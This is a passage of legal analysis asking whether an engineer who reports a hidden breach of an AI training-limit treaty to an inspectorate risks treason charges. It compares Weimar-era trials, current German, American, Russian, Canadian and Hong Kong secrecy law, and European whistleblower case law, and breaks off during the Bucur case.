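A special court in Munich tried Fechenbach, who had been secretary to Kurt Eisner, the first premier of republican Bavaria. The judge's own expert testified that some of the reports had helped the Reich by exposing Bavarian separatists with French backing, but the judge still convicted Fechenbach. Under pressure from Berlin, Bavaria later pardoned him, but it insisted on pardoning Adolf Hitler at the same time.

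The other three cases went to the Reichsgericht, the supreme court in Leipzig. Oehme had published his reports just after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, and the court thought news of German war fever might encourage France to go further. It called his reports untrue but held that whether they were true affected only the sentence. Küster's newspaper printed Jacob's articles about a 1925 ferry accident that drowned eighty soldiers during an exercise. Jacob claimed many of the dead were illegal temporary volunteers. The judges found this false but convicted both men of attempted treason because the men had believed it. An amnesty spared them from serving their sentences.

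Ossietzky edited the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, which published Kreiser's article on aviation in March 1929. A later decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1992), summarises the Reichsgericht's judgment against him. The article revealed that a "Section M" at a Berlin airfield was a military unit with thirty to forty aircraft, and that officials had moved and renamed it to disguise it. The court accepted that this was true. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December. He later received the Nobel Peace Prize, and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment by the Gestapo.

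Tscheu cites research that found only eleven cases in which the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this kind of treason, most of them linked to the communist movement. Critics at the time said there had been more than 600 convictions in one year. The chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, replied that this was the number of pending cases, because his office had to open a file on every complaint, and that only four had ended in conviction.

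The Foreign Office also had many cases delayed or dropped. In 1925 the ministries agreed to suspend all pending proceedings to avoid disturbing the talks that led to the Locarno treaties. Tscheu concludes that the court mostly followed the foreign policy of the day, and that its rulings do not show consistent hostility to the republic. The files support this conclusion well in the journalists' cases. But it also means that anyone deciding whether to report a violation faces a risk of prison that depends partly on how inconvenient a trial would be for the government at the time.

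### Why the supreme court protected illegal secrets

The 1928 judgment, evidently the one against Küster and Jacob, gives the court's fullest reasoning. A law journal printed it in 1929 as *Landesverratsvorschriften und Vertrag von Versailles* ("Treason provisions and the Treaty of Versailles"). The defence had a good argument that exposing a breach of the treaty could hardly be treason. Parliament had enacted the treaty as German law, and the constitution even gave it precedence over the constitution's own articles, so anybody who exposed a breach of the treaty also exposed a breach of German law.

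The judges replied that no clause of the treaty had repealed or limited section 92, and that a state cannot give up its natural right to defend its interests. The constitution made the general rules of international law binding in Germany, but the judges held that none of those rules allows citizens to tell a foreign government about unlawful conditions that their own country needs to keep secret. In their view, the duty to keep treaties in good faith binds only the states that sign them. They held that citizens owe loyalty to their own state first, and that citizens who want the law enforced must go to the domestic authorities, never to foreign governments.

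A year later the court went further and held, according to the summary in *Spionagegesetz* (1931), that the Versailles treaty has no bearing on what national defence requires Germany to keep secret.

Under dualism, a treaty changes domestic law only when the legislature enacts it. This doctrine goes further, since the German legislature had enacted the treaty. An engineer would therefore need a statute that both copies the AI treaty into national law and gives individuals a right to report violations.

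The advice to use domestic authorities is the weakest part of the judges' reasoning, since the army was one of those authorities. Lawyers for Küster and Jacob said the defence ministry never reacted to reports of illegal rearmament. Wilhelm Groener, who became defence minister in 1928, confirmed that under his predecessor nobody had known which office should receive a complaint. The judges considered this irrelevant because the two men had not tried to complain.

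Ebermayer had taken a different view in April 1922, in an opinion on a case about hidden weapons. He argued that Germany's real interest was to fulfil the treaty as far as it could and admit where it had not yet succeeded. He thought news of an illegal arms depot did little harm, because the government could answer that it was looking for such depots itself, and that prosecuting the person who revealed one did more damage, because it suggested that the government wanted to hide the depot.

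German treason trials drew attention abroad to the country's disarmament. In May 1924 a member of the British parliament raised the case against Erich Zeigner, a former premier of Saxony who had disclosed links between the army and illegal forces. The member treated the case as part of Germany's evasion of disarmament (Hansard, 1924). A week after the verdict against Ossietzky, the former foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain asked about it in the House of Commons and linked it to disarmament (Hansard, 1931). The *New York Evening Post*, which Tscheu quotes, said the court had "effectively confirmed the accusation" about German aviation.

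Ebermayer's opinion is of limited help to the engineer, because he would still have prosecuted a report which implied that the authorities favoured or tolerated the violation, as the engineer's report alleges. He was lenient towards people who exposed rogue officers or private militias. In an AI case, that leniency would cover someone who revealed that a company or an agency was breaking the limit without ministers' knowledge.

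### Informants who went to the Allied inspectors

The engineer tells only an inspection body, so Germans who informed Allied inspectors are a closer match than journalists. Until early 1927, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, made up of officers from the victorious powers, worked in Germany to check whether the country was disarming. Its officers could go where they pleased and demand documents, but the International News Service, an American agency, noted that it was dangerous for Germans to supply them with information. It reported that the Munich police had arrested three young mechanics for high treason because they had allegedly tried to sell information to the Allies.

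Walter Bullerjahn's case is better documented. He worked at an arms and engineering company in Berlin, where inspectors from an Allied commission found hidden weapons. In December 1925 the Reichsgericht sentenced him to fifteen years' penal servitude for betraying the weapons store to the commission for money. *High Treason*, a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that the trial took place behind closed doors.

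The conviction depended heavily on a secret witness. In 1928 it emerged that he was Baron von Gontard, a director of the company, who said he had heard about the betrayal from British members of the commission. Bullerjahn's mother campaigned for years. The court retried the case in November 1932 and this time heard Gontard in public. His evidence was flimsy and contradicted his earlier account, so the judges acquitted Bullerjahn, according to Papers Past's *German Dreyfus*. He had spent six years in prison.

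The acquittal did not change the law, because the judges freed Bullerjahn for lack of proof that he had told the inspectors anything and did not rule that a German was free to do so. His sentence had been ten times as long as Ossietzky's. Tscheu found that journalists generally received much milder sentences than other people convicted of treason, and none of the journalists went to the harsh type of prison where Bullerjahn was held. The alleged payment probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the courts seem to have treated a confidential report to the body entitled to the information as a worse crime than publishing such information.

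An AI inspectorate would differ importantly from the commission, whose officers worked for Germany's former enemies and which gave Germany no seat. A judge in the 1920s could therefore easily call the commission foreign.

### The refusal to reopen Ossietzky's case

Ossietzky's daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed her appeal on 3 December 1992. German law allows a court to reopen a final judgment only on narrow grounds, such as new facts or evidence, and a mistake of law, however serious, is not one of them. The court therefore declined to examine whether the Reichsgericht had been right to treat exposure of illegal rearmament as treason.

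The daughter's new facts on secrecy came from two historians, who gave expert opinions that the Allies, and especially the French army, already knew about German air rearmament. The court replied that general knowledge was not enough and that she had to show foreign governments had known the particular details for which her father was convicted. The French intelligence report on which the historians relied was dated six days after the article, and one of the historians conceded that the article had added details to what the Allies knew.

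She also accused the judges of 1931 of deliberately perverting the law. She argued that her father had exposed conduct that was punishable in Germany itself, since decrees of 1926 had made it a crime to build military aircraft. The court held that she had raised this too late. It added that, by the standards of the time, the view that an illegal fact could still be a secret was not completely untenable. According to a defence lawyer's shorthand notes, the judges of 1931 had accepted that the army might feel obliged by necessity to build an air force in breach of the treaty, but they allowed her father no such excuse for reporting it.

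The 1992 decision is unsatisfying, but it concerns procedure and the law as it stood in 1931, which Parliament changed in 1968.

### What German law provides now

The 1968 reform followed the *Spiegel* affair of 1962, in which police arrested the publisher and several journalists of a news magazine over an article on defence. Section 93 of the *Criminal Code* now defines a state secret as something that only a limited number of people can access and that Germany must keep from a foreign power to avoid a risk of serious detriment to its external security. This is narrower than "the good of the Reich", and diplomatic embarrassment alone should not make something a state secret.

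Under Section 93(2), facts that violate the free democratic basic order are not state secrets. Neither are facts that violate international arms control agreements, if Germany hides them from its treaty partners. Both exclusions apply even if an official has stamped the facts secret.

Concealment from the treaty partners is part of the test, so the exclusion might not apply to a violation that every partner already knows about. Germany could then go on protecting the details from everyone else. This would have mattered in the 1920s, because the Allied governments knew about most of the illegal rearmament and, according to Tscheu, tolerated some of it.

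Under this law Ossietzky should go free, provided that the Allies did not already know what he published. Bullerjahn might still be convicted if he had done what prosecutors alleged. Section 97a punishes anyone who communicates an illegal secret to a foreign power or one of its intermediaries and so creates a risk of serious detriment to Germany's external security. The German text, reprinted in Hessisches Kultusministerium's *Auszug aus dem StGB* (2025), calls this "Verrat illegaler Geheimnisse", the betrayal of illegal secrets. The penalty is the same as for treason, at least one year in prison, or five years to life in especially serious cases. Abuse of a position of responsibility normally makes a case especially serious, so the official in variant A could face the longer sentence. Obtaining an illegal secret in order to pass it to a foreign power is also a crime, so the official could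 be guilty before sending anything.

The usual justification for section 97a is that disclosure at home lets the public and parliament stop the violation, whereas a foreign power may exploit it. This is partly right, since a rival state that secretly learned about a hidden data centre might prefer to attack it or copy the model and say nothing. But the reasoning applies poorly to an inspectorate, whose job is to get the violation stopped.

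### Is an AI limit an arms limit?

The translation of section 93(2) uses the phrase "arms control agreements". The German term, *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, means limits on armaments, which is a little narrower. A treaty that bans autonomous weapons or AI control of nuclear forces would clearly qualify, but a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model is a harder case.

Prosecutors would point out that such a limit applies to chatbots and drug research as well as to weapons. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, for example, caps training runs whatever the model is for. Its main purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, and a judge might see the cap as a safety rule for a dangerous technology, more like a pesticide ban than a limit on tanks.

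The engineer has two good replies. First, arms control often covers things with civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts ordinary industrial chemicals, and the Versailles treaty restricted German aviation because civil aircraft could hide an air force, which was also the subject of Kreiser's article. Second, German criminal law forbids courts to extend an offence by analogy but lets them extend an exception that favours the defendant. A court could therefore treat an AI limit as a limit on armaments, even if it is not literally one, when states agreed on it for reasons of military security.

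The outcome might depend on who runs the project. If the armed forces or an intelligence agency is training the model, there is a strong argument that the treaty's limit counts as an arms limit. The argument is much weaker if an economics ministry is training it to help German industry, although the danger to other countries may be the same. The drafters of an AI treaty could remove most of the doubt by stating that its limits count as arms limits, and the German parliament could do so by adding a few words to section 93(2).

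### Is the inspectorate a foreign power under German law?

The Code does not define "foreign power", but it uses broader terms elsewhere. Section 87, on sabotage, and section 100, on relations that endanger peace, refer to a "government, organisation or institution" outside Germany. Other sections mention international organisations separately from states. A defence lawyer could argue that parliament would have used such terms in the treason provisions if it had meant them to cover an inspectorate.

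That argument is fairly strong but not conclusive, because parliament added some of those sections at other times and for other purposes. Prosecutors could also call the inspectorate an intermediary of the governments that receive its findings. This stretches the text, which refers to a foreign power and "one of *its* intermediaries". A secretariat that serves a hundred states, including Germany, is not an intermediary of any one of them, although an inspector who secretly reports to a ministry at home is.

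The two open questions combine as follows. Every offence in the table requires a risk of serious detriment to Germany's external security.

| | Inspectorate is a foreign power | Inspectorate is not a foreign power |
|---|---|---|
| **AI limit is an arms limit** | Section 97a: one year to life | No offence under sections 94 to 97a |
| **AI limit is not an arms limit** | Section 94: one year to life | Section 95: six months to five years, or up to ten in especially serious cases |

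The exclusion of illegal secrets in section 93(2) helps the engineer only if the inspectorate is not a foreign power. If it is a foreign power, the penalty is the same whether or not the secret was illegal. If the secret was legal and the inspectorate is not a foreign power, section 95 applies if an official agency has kept the information secret or had others do so. An engineer who also meant to benefit a foreign government could still be charged under section 94.

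The top right-hand corner is the engineer's best position in any of the countries considered so far, but it is not completely safe. The exclusion covers the facts that violate the treaty, but not obviously the guards' schedule, the names of intelligence staff or the design of a lawful weapon in the same file. Officials also have a separate duty of confidentiality. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of Werner Pätsch, an employee of the domestic intelligence service who had revealed that it used Allied wiretaps to get around the constitution. The court did not convict him of treason but sentenced him to four months for breach of official secrecy. The employee in variant B has no duty of confidentiality unless the state has formally imposed one. A tip like the one in variant C is less likely to include a lawful secret.

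German law gives a German who wants to expose a breach of an arms limit a reason to go to a newspaper rather than the inspectorate. Under sections 94 to 97a, newspaper publication is fairly safe, while a sealed letter to the inspectorate may or may not count as treason. Yet the letter would usually do less damage, because it would let inspectors confirm the violation without telling hostile intelligence services where the data centre is.

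### What happens if the engineer is wrong

Section 97b covers people who disclose a genuine state secret because they mistakenly believe that it is an illegal one. They are still punishable if any one of these is true:

- they can be blamed for the mistake
- they did not act in order to prevent the supposed violation
- the disclosure was not an appropriate means of preventing it

A disclosure is normally an appropriate means only if the person has first asked a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, for help. Officials and soldiers who received the secret in that capacity must also have gone to a superior first.

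This matters for AI because the engineer could easily be wrong. The logs may show a run above the limit that the inspectorate had secretly approved, or several smaller runs that together look like a large one. The engineer may have the facts right but be mistaken about the law, if a court later decides that an AI limit is not an arms limit. Either way, an engineer who had written straight to the inspectorate would probably lose the benefit of section 97b.

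An engineer who is right about the violation does not have to ask anyone before disclosing it. But nobody can be sure of being right in advance, so it is sensible to approach a member of the Bundestag first, preferably one from the opposition. Members of parliament are a better outlet than the American inspectors general because they do not work for the government, but approaching one still gives the state time to move the chips. An official's duty to warn a superior is worse, since the superior may be running the project.

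Oddly, a person who tells a foreign power a secret they believe is illegal can also be convicted under section 97a if they are right, but might escape conviction under section 97b if they are blamelessly mistaken. A court could avoid this result by holding that a letter to a foreign power is never an appropriate means. It is uncertain whether a court would hold the same about a letter to an inspectorate.

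### The American ban on classifying illegality

The United States has a similar-sounding rule in Executive Order 13526, which forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, "in order to" conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials who knowingly break the order can lose their jobs or their authority to classify.

Unlike section 93(2), which depends on the fact itself, the rule depends on the official's purpose. An official who classifies the location of a secret data centre can say, perhaps truthfully, that the aim was to protect it from Chinese hackers. As long as there is a genuine security reason, the violation can stay classified. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York took this approach, holding that the freedom of information law allowed the government to withhold records of the CIA's waterboarding of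 prisoners even if the practice was illegal.

It is also doubtful that breaching a treaty counts as a violation of "law" under the order. The US Constitution calls treaties the law of the land, but American courts do not enforce many of them unless Congress has passed a statute.

A defendant would have even more trouble relying on the rule at trial. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Courts have also rejected similar defenses under the secrecy statutes. In the 1962 case of Irvin Scarbeck, a diplomat who had passed documents to Polish agents, an appeals court held that a government employee charged under section 783 cannot argue that the documents should never have been classified. Another appeals court said the same about section 798 in 1979, when it upheld the conviction of Christopher Boyce, who had sold satellite secrets to the Soviet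 Union. Both courts read the statutes to require only that the information was classified, whether or not it should have been. However, neither man had exposed any wrongdoing, so the judges had little reason to look for an exception.

Section 793 leaves slightly more room for argument because it does not mention classification. The engineer could argue that officials classified the memorandum to hide a violation, so its classification proves little about whether it relates to national defence. A jury might give this some weight, but evidence of a treaty violation could still meet the section's test of harm to the United States or advantage to another country.

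The order does offer an internal procedure. People with authorised access who believe in good faith that information is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification, and agencies may not retaliate against them. They can appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. An engineer whose challenge succeeded could show that the memorandum was no longer classified, although the agency would still have to approve its release. But everyone on the panel works for the executive branch, and the President can change the order at any time.

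### Russia's list of facts that may not be secret

On paper, Russian law limits secrecy more than American law does. Article 7 of the 1993 law on state secrets lists facts that officials may not classify at all, including disasters that threaten people's health, the state of the environment, violations of human rights, and unlawful acts by state bodies and officials. Officials who classify such facts are liable, and citizens can challenge the decision in court.

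A hidden breach of an AI treaty could count as an unlawful act by a state body under Article 7. The Russian constitution makes the country's treaties part of its legal system, so the engineer would not have to explain why breaching a treaty breaks the law. The official's reason for classifying the information does not matter either. Article 7 is also broader than the German exclusion, which does not cover treaties outside arms control.

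Two cases from the 1990s, when Russian courts were fairly independent, show how this worked in practice. Vil Mirzayanov had worked for many years at the Moscow institute that developed nerve agents. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia was still developing a new type of chemical weapon, later known as Novichok, while it negotiated a ban. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October. His closed trial began in early 1994, amid protests from foreign scientists and diplomats, and prosecutors dropped the case that March because they found no crime in his actions.

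The case supports the engineer only in part. Mirzayanov said he had revealed no formulas or other technical details, and the investigators relied on lists of secrets that were themselves secret. He also had not exposed a breach of a treaty in force, because Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, four months after the article, and it took effect in 1997. He showed that the government was preparing to sign a treaty it did not seem to intend to honor, which arguably mattered as much to the other negotiators as a breach would have. Section 93(2) would not have covered him either.

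Alexander Nikitin, a retired naval captain and former nuclear safety inspector, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive waste and ageing submarines in Russia's Northern Fleet. The FSB arrested him in February 1996 and accused him of treason. He spent ten months in jail. A St Petersburg court acquitted him in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2000. Its presidium rejected prosecutors' last attempt to reopen the case that September.

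Nikitin's defence could cite Article 7 and the constitutional right to information about the environment, but he was acquitted mainly because the prosecution had relied on secret and retroactive decrees to define state secrets. The Russian constitution does not allow the state to punish people on that basis. Russia has since fixed much of this weakness by putting its list of secrets into published law, so an engineer could not count on the prosecution making the same mistake.

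The later case of Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist who had reported on the navy's dumping of radioactive waste at sea, shows how prosecutors can get around Article 7. In 2001 a military court rejected most of the charges but convicted him of treason over notes he had taken at a meeting of naval commanders. A memorandum about a hidden data centre would probably also contain something that Article 7 does not cover, such as the unit that guards it. Even if a court found no secret in the file, it could convict the engineer of treason by assistance.

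### Vanunu and a programme that broke no arms treaty

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He secretly took some sixty photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London, which published his account in October 1986. Nuclear experts concluded from it that Israel's nuclear arsenal was much larger than most people had thought. By then an Israeli agent had lured him to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel. In 1988 a court convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. He served the full sentence, including more than eleven years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities forbade him to leave the country or to speak to foreigners without permission.

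Vanunu said he wanted to inform the world and start a public debate. The Israeli Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1990. It reasoned that someone who knows that a disclosure will almost certainly help the enemy can be treated as intending that result, much as an English jury may infer intent from foresight.

Vanunu could not have claimed that he had exposed an illegal secret. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its arsenal did not violate that treaty, and no inspectorate had a right to know about Dimona. The most relevant promise Israel had made was to Norway, in a 1959 agreement to use Norwegian heavy water, a material for reactors, only for peaceful purposes. A German lawyer could perhaps have built an argument on that agreement if Vanunu had shown what happened to the water. But his photographs mainly showed that Israel was making bombs, and outside that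 agreement it had not promised anyone that it wouldn't.

An engineer whose country had stayed out of the AI treaty would be in much the same position. The secret model might be as dangerous as one built in breach of the treaty, and the engineer's motives might be just as good. But the government would not have deceived any treaty partners, and the engineer would have to argue that the public needed to know about a legal programme.

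## Defences based on the public interest

Someone who exposes a legal but dangerous programme, as Vanunu did, can only argue that people needed to know about it. A public-interest defence lets a court accept that argument and acquit the discloser if the value of the disclosure outweighs its harm. American law has no such defence, Britain has not adopted the one its Law Commission proposed, and the Australian review's proposal for journalists would not cover a confidential report. Canada and Hong Kong have versions with strict limits. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test to the members of the Council of Europe, including Britain and Germany.

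### Necessity, intent and leniency

The defence of necessity, which Katharine Gunn planned to use, is narrower than a public-interest defence because English judges have mostly limited it to cases of imminent danger to life. A public-interest defence can also cover harm that is slow, uncertain or already past, such as an illegal training run that ended last month.

A defendant who lacked the required intent has not committed the offence. For example, if the law requires a purpose to harm the state, an engineer who reports secret information to an international body without that purpose is not guilty, whether or not the disclosure did any good. With a public-interest defence, the engineer can admit to having known that the report would damage the government and still be acquitted if the public benefit outweighed the damage.

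A judge who respects the defendant's motive may impose a shorter sentence, but only after conviction. The defendant is left with a criminal record, and prosecutors can still use the maximum penalty to press for a guilty plea.

### The arguments for and against

Secrecy laws let the executive decide what others may know, including about its own misconduct. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, observe that in many countries courts are least independent when a government invokes national security. If judges, legislators and reporters cannot find out about a violation, an insider may be the only person who can reveal it. The Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* adds that whistleblowers drive changes in the law by showing that some secrets were of overriding public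 interest. A public interest defence might also deter violations, since officials would know that any of their staff could expose them and go free. That effect is hard to measure, and probably small where the defence has never succeeded.

Governments object that an employee cannot see the whole harm. An engineer who discloses the address of a building containing chips may not know that it also houses an intelligence unit, and an acquittal does not make the address secret again. Supporters of the defence reply that the court weighs the harm against the public interest, using evidence the employee never saw, and that an employee who misjudged the harm can go to prison. The defence therefore doesn't make employees judges in their own case, but it doesn't undo the damage either. A statute can limit the damage by protecting only the disclosures needed to show the wrongdoing. The South China Morning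 Post's *Should Hong Kong’s proposed domestic national security law include a public interest defence?* quotes one participant in the debate who had more faith in employees, and thought that anyone holding a document would have the common sense to know which disclosures were very likely to endanger national security.

Another worry is that prosecutors may have to reveal further secrets at trial to prove that the disclosure did more harm than good. Judges can reduce this risk with closed hearings and edited summaries. The Tshwane Principles would place the remaining risk on the state, by having the court halt the case if the government withholds information that a fair trial requires. A guilty defendant could exploit that rule by demanding files the government will never release, but defendants already have this leverage even where there is no public interest defence, as the collapse of Katharine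 Gunn's trial showed. When the charge concerns the disclosure of a hidden treaty violation, the other parties to the treaty were already entitled to know much of what the trial would reveal.

Opponents also point to internal channels, such as inspectors general and parliamentary committees, which can examine a secret without spreading it. This argument is convincing for a corrupt contract or a bullying commander, but weaker when the head of government ordered the violation. A legislature can compromise by requiring people to try internal channels first, though in the test case this would identify the engineer and give officials time to move the chips.

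A public interest defence also has a drawback for informants, who cannot know beforehand how a court will weigh the interests. A cautious person may therefore stay silent even where the law would have protected them.

### Canada: section 15

Section 15 of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (1985) sets out a public interest defence with four steps that a defendant must satisfy.

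1. The charge must be under section 13 or 14. Both apply only to people "permanently bound to secrecy": staff of listed security and intelligence bodies, and others who have received a personal notice, who can include a contractor's employees. Section 14 punishes disclosure of "special operational information", such as the identity of a secret source, plans for military operations or methods of covert surveillance, with up to 14 years in prison. Section 13 covers purported information of this kind, true or false, and carries just under five years.
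2. The person must have acted to disclose an offence under an Act of Parliament. They must reasonably believe that somebody has committed it, is committing it or is about to commit it while performing duties for the Canadian government.
3. The person must first have taken the concern, with all the relevant information, to the head of their department or, if that was not practical, to the Deputy Attorney General. If no answer came within a reasonable time, they must have gone to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a watchdog body, and waited again. The only exception is for a disclosure that was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.
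4. The public interest in disclosure must outweigh the public interest in secrecy. The court considers seven factors, including how serious the offence was, whether the person disclosed more than was reasonably necessary, what alternatives they tried and how much harm they risked.

The defendant has to prove all this, and most engineers would fail at the second step. Breaking a treaty is a statutory offence only if Parliament has made it one, and the offence would have to apply to people who work for the government, not just to private companies.

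The third step has an odd gap because the text covers only a failure to reply. If the department head replies that everything is in order, the engineer has arguably done all that the Act requires and may go outside official channels. But if the department head doesn't reply and the watchdog sends an unhelpful reply, the engineer seems to lose the defence. A judge might correct this, but relying on that would be risky.

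Sections 13 and 14 apply regardless of who receives the information, so the section 15 defence could in principle protect a report to an inspectorate. Prosecutors could avoid that defence by charging the official under section 16 or 17, which punish certain disclosures to a "foreign entity" with up to life in prison and to which section 15 does not apply. Whether an inspectorate is a foreign entity depends on how a court reads the words "group or association of foreign powers". An official could therefore at least raise the defence after revealing special operational information to a Toronto newspaper, but might not be able to after sending the same page to the inspectorate.

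The location of a civilian data centre is probably not special operational information. If so, an engineer who revealed it would not be liable under section 14, but could still be charged under section 4, an older leak offence to which the public interest defence does not apply either.

Nobody appears to have won an acquittal under section 15. In the best-known trial under section 14, Cameron Ortis, a senior intelligence official in the federal police, argued that he had acted with authority as part of a secret operation, which is a different defence. The jury convicted him in November 2023.

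### Hong Kong: "specified disclosure"

Hong Kong's government first included a public-interest defence in its 2003 security bill, which it abandoned after mass protests. Heung reports in *Hong Kong’s Article 23 bill includes public interest defence* that the government included the defence again in March 2024 after suggestions from the public. The Safeguarding National Security Ordinance calls the protected act a "specified disclosure" and sets three conditions.

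1. The purpose is to reveal either something that seriously affects the government's lawful performance of its functions, or a serious threat to public order, public safety or public health.
2. The person disclosed no more than was necessary for that purpose.
3. The public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the public interest in secrecy. The court looks at much the same factors as in Canada, including whether the person could have taken another practicable step first.

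As written, this is more generous than section 15. The engineer does not have to show that anyone committed an offence, and reporting internally is only one of the factors to be weighed. A secret training run above an agreed limit could well be a serious threat to public safety, and the engineer could cite the treaty as evidence that governments thought so when they set the limit.

As introduced, the bill denied the defence to public officers and government contractors who disclose state secrets they hold through their work, people who take state secrets out of Hong Kong, and people who disclose information acquired by espionage. The official in variant A would thus have no defence. The company employee in variant B might have one if the company did not work for the government and the employee posted the logs instead of taking them out of Hong Kong.

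Hong Kong's definition of a state secret covers economic and technological development, and the law professor Albert Chen told the South China Morning Post that it was "indeed very broad". Heung reported that one journalists' group feared the threshold for the public interest defence was too high. JURIST's *Unpacking Hong Kong’s New National Security Law Features* (2024) assesses both the definition and the defence against principles drawn up by international lawyers.

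The three conditions do not exclude foreign or international recipients. But the defence does not apply to the ordinance's espionage offence, which covers information meant for an "external force". Nor does it apply to Beijing's 2020 law against supplying state secrets abroad, which overrides local law where the two conflict. The defence therefore mainly protects disclosures inside Hong Kong. No defendant is known to have used it successfully, and the first convictions under the ordinance, in September 2024, were for sedition.

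### The Tshwane Principles

The Tshwane Principles offer legislators a model with fewer pitfalls. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them with advice from more than 500 experts in over 70 countries, finishing in Tshwane, South Africa, in June 2013. They do not bind states, but an advocate can cite them as a summary of good practice.

The Tshwane Principles protect "public personnel", including contractors and subcontractors, in two stages. The first stage covers protected disclosures, for which a person should face no criminal or civil proceedings. The information must show wrongdoing in one of eleven categories, among them criminal offences, dangers to public health and safety, and the deliberate concealment of either. The person needs reasonable grounds for believing that it does, but does not have to prove it. Motive is irrelevant unless the person knew the information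 was false.

The eleven categories include violations of international humanitarian law but not breach of a treaty. An engineer would probably rely on the danger to public safety and its concealment. This argument should work for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but less well for one that mainly divides computing power among states.

A person may disclose information to an independent oversight body, or to "another body competent to investigate the matter", without reporting internally first. Public disclosure is subject to stricter conditions. The person must have tried the other channels without success, or have reasonably feared retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or have had no such body to turn to, or have faced a serious and imminent danger. They must also have disclosed only what was reasonably necessary, and have reasonably believed that the benefit of disclosure outweighed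 the harm.

An inspectorate is plainly competent to investigate a breach of its own treaty. It is also independent as the Principles define the term, meaning free from the executive's influence, and more so than an inspector general whom the President can dismiss. But the drafters evidently had domestic bodies in mind, since they expected states to "establish or identify" these bodies and national law to regulate how they keep secrets. A state that ratified an AI treaty has arguably identified the inspectorate as such a body. This is a good argument, but no court has had to rule on it.

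The second stage is a public-interest defence for "all disclosures" that the first stage does not protect. It would therefore cover a letter to an inspectorate even if the inspectorate did not qualify as an oversight body. The defence uses a balancing list much like Canada's, but the disclosure does not have to concern an offence. Failure to report internally counts against the defendant but does not decide the case.

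A further principle would remove criminal penalties for disclosure to the public. If a state keeps such penalties, they should apply only to narrow categories such as nuclear weapons data, codes and the names of covert agents. The principle covers disclosure to the public or to someone who is meant to publish the information. It does not cover confidential reports, presumably because the drafters did not want to protect people who secretly pass information to foreign governments. As a result, it also excludes people who report in confidence to an inspectorate.

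### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in turning public interest protections into binding law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it for reasons that include national security. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Court first set out when Article 10 protects a whistleblower. Iacob Guja headed the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. 5RB's *Guja v Moldova* recounts that he gave a newspaper two letters, one from the deputy speaker of parliament and one from a deputy minister, which suggested political interference in a criminal case against police officers. His office dismissed him, and the Court held that the dismissal violated Article 10.

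The European Court of Human Rights refined the six *Guja* criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* in February 2023. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC. After a television programme exposed the tax deals that PwC arranged for multinational companies in Luxembourg, he offered the programme's journalist more material and handed over sixteen documents, mostly tax returns. Luxembourg's courts fined him 1,000 euros, reasoning that his documents added little and had harmed his employer. The European Court found that they had interpreted the public interest too narrowly and weighed only the harm to PwC. It repeated the balancing, this time including the harm to PwC's clients and to professional secrecy, and still found for Halet.

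The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary by the Court's registry, sets out the criteria as they now stand.

- Channel: reporting to superiors is normally best, and going to the public is a last resort. A person may go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable or likely to lead to retaliation, or if the wrongdoing is central to what the employer does.
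- Authenticity: the person must check the information as far as possible, but keeps the protection if it later turns out to be wrong.
- Good faith: the Court looks for personal gain, grievances and other hidden motives, and considers whom the person chose to tell.
- Public interest: this weighs most when the information reveals unlawful acts, less when the acts are legal but reprehensible, and least when it only feeds a public controversy.
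- Harm: the Court counts all the damage from the disclosure, to the employer and to others.
- Punishment: a severe penalty, above all a criminal one, is harder to justify, because it discourages other people from reporting.

The judges consider each of the six criteria and then decide on the whole, with no criterion ranking above the others. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, writes that the Court used the *Halet* judgment to confirm and refine the earlier test. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the result still fell short for whistleblowers. Assessing six factors together makes it difficult to predict how a case will be decided, and *Halet* shows how far judges can disagree about the same sixteen documents.

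The Court said that the public interest can also be assessed at the international level, or with regard to other states and their citizens, which helps the engineer a great deal. A British court that asked only whether the disclosure was good for Britain would apply the test too narrowly.

### Intelligence and military secrets: Bucur and Pasko

*Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013) applied the criteria to a disclosure from an intelligence agency. Constantin Bucur worked in the telephone surveillance department of the Romanian Intelligence Service and noticed signs that it was tapping journalists and politicians illegally. His superiors rebuffed him. He then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service, who advised him to go public because the committee would do nothing. In May 1996 he held a press conference and presented recordings of tapped calls. A military court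 gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

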